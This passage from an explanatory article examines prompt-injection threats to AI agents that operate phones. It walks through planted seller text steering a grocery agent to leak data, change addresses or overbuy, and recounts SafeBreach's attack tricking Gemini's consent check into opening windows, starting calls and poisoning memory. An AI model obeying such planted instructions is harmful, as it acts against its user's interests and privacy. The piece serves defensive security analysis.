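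In one set of tests, the agent completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for an earlier design that also separated the two models. No attack succeeded against it. It was tested on desktop software and websites, so it would need further work before it could protect a phone.

If the phone has no such separation, the planted paragraph reaches the model that controls the agent. The model may recognise the trick. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on what the seller wants.

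Text that the agent reads might direct it to open the user's banking app. In Computer Control, Android would block this if the app wasn't on the list of allowed apps. On a cloud phone, the agent would find no bank account unless the user had signed in to one there. An agent with accessibility control could open the banking app on the user's handset, and only the agent's own software or the bank's checks could stop it.

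The agent could still send out the user's order history. It needs the messaging app to text the flatmate, so a list of allowed apps wouldn't stop it from texting the seller, but a rule that allowed texts only to the flatmate would. If the agent left every message as a draft, the user could also notice the wrong number. Neither control would necessarily catch an old address or a pregnancy test added to the message meant for the flatmate. Doubao caused this kind of leak with a seminar passcode.

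An attacker could still get the agent to change the delivery address, because this happens inside the grocery app, which the agent is allowed to use. Google says Gemini aims to ask before changing an address, but the attacker's text may affect whether the model asks. The shop could require the user's fingerprint for a new address, regardless of the model's output. Without that check, the user could still notice the change at checkout, but people often approve requests that contain a harmful detail.

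**Choosing the seller's milk.** The seller's paragraph might claim that its milk, at £6 a carton, is the user's usual milk under a new name. Choosing milk is part of the task, so the agent's permissions allow it. A £70 spending limit won't stop the purchase either if the order total only rises from £62 to £66. To catch the switch, the user has to notice the brand or the price in the basket.

The last harm falls within the authority the user gave the agent. Android can detect that the agent has left the grocery app, but not whether £6 is too much for milk. A seller could cause this harm with a false claim about the product, without writing any instruction to the agent. Shops already use advertising to influence people's choices, and no permission system can clearly separate persuasive listings from malicious ones.

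Limited permissions also don't prevent every mistake an agent can make without an attacker. An agent that misreads "six eggs" as six boxes of eggs uses the same permissions as one that orders correctly.

### When the assistant itself fails

All of these controls depend on at least one part of the system still working. Zou and colleagues call the permissions of Doubao's app-operating component "God Mode" and describe the agent as a single point of failure. In their view, an attacker who took control of the agent could take over the whole device.

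Computer Control limits the damage a compromised assistant can do because Android enforces the restrictions outside the assistant. An attacker who controlled the assistant's code could still use an open session, but would have to get past Android's checks to enter an unlisted app. The attacker would also have access to the assistant's other powers and anything the user had told it. If the user had chosen "Always allow", the attacker could start new sessions without another dialog.

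Two problems with Gemini show why those other powers matter. Neither involved screen automation.

SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security company planted instructions in messages that reached the phone as notifications. When the user asked Gemini to read the notifications aloud, it also processed the instructions. The researcher got Gemini to open a house's connected window, start a video call that showed the user, and save false information in its long-term memory. Gemini also scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every evening.

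Google already had a defence against instructions of this kind. SafeBreach inferred that the defence checked whether the user's "yes" fitted the question Gemini had just asked. The attack made Gemini ask a question the user didn't notice or understand, followed by a harmless one. The user answered the harmless question, and Gemini treated the answer as consent to the first.

That is a confirmation gate failing because the attacker could influence the prompt. Android's own dialogs and apps' checkout pages avoid this weakness.

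SafeBreach reported the problem to Google in August 2025. In November, several months before screen automation reached phones, Google confirmed that an improved classifier had stopped the attacks. Because Google controls Gemini centrally, it can improve a defence for many users at once, but an undetected weakness could also affect all of them.

The other problem required physical access to the phone rather than planted text. Bitdefender reports that someone holding a locked Android 16 phone could send text or WhatsApp messages as its owner without entering the PIN, if the owner had enabled Gemini on the lock screen. Google confirmed the flaw in July and promised a fix, according to TechNews' *Gemini 漏洞讓 Android 16 手機免解鎖也能傳訊息* (2026). Limiting which apps Gemini can operate through the screen would not have prevented this, because Gemini could already send messages without operating apps that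 way.

A user can reduce this risk by giving the assistant fewer permissions and turning off lock-screen access, but the assistant needs some permissions to be useful. If it can text the flatmate when the groceries are due, a serious flaw in the assistant may let someone else send texts too.

### What ten resisted attacks can prove

Doubao resisted all ten prompt injections in the comparison with Aura, which is encouraging, but ten is too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate.

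Suppose the agent obeys a planted instruction with probability *p*, and that the tests are independent. The chance that it resists all ten is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. To find the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.259

An agent that obeyed about 26% of such instructions would still pass all ten tests one time in 20. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but ten tests are too few to tell. To bring the 95% upper limit on that rate below 1%, the agent would have to resist 299 attacks in a row.

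The same caution applies to the attacks that succeeded. Mobile-Use with Gemma obeyed the grocery note in all five trials, but the true rate at which it obeys could be as low as 55%. With Qwen it resisted in all five, but that rate could still be as high as 45%. The 20 successes in 20 trials in the study by Zhang and colleagues are stronger evidence, with a lower limit of about 86% for that agent and attack.

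These limits also hold only if future attacks resemble the tests. Attackers choose their methods deliberately and can keep trying until one works. Zou and colleagues suspect that Doubao's developers had protected it against familiar attacks. When the researchers hid a harmful request in a memo with blanks to fill in, Doubao completed the memo despite its perfect score on the ten injections.

Even a low attack success rate can produce many victims. If a malicious listing reached 100,000 agents and only 1% followed its instructions, the seller would have misled 1,000 of them. The harm to each user would depend on whether the agent could access a bank account or only buy the wrong product.
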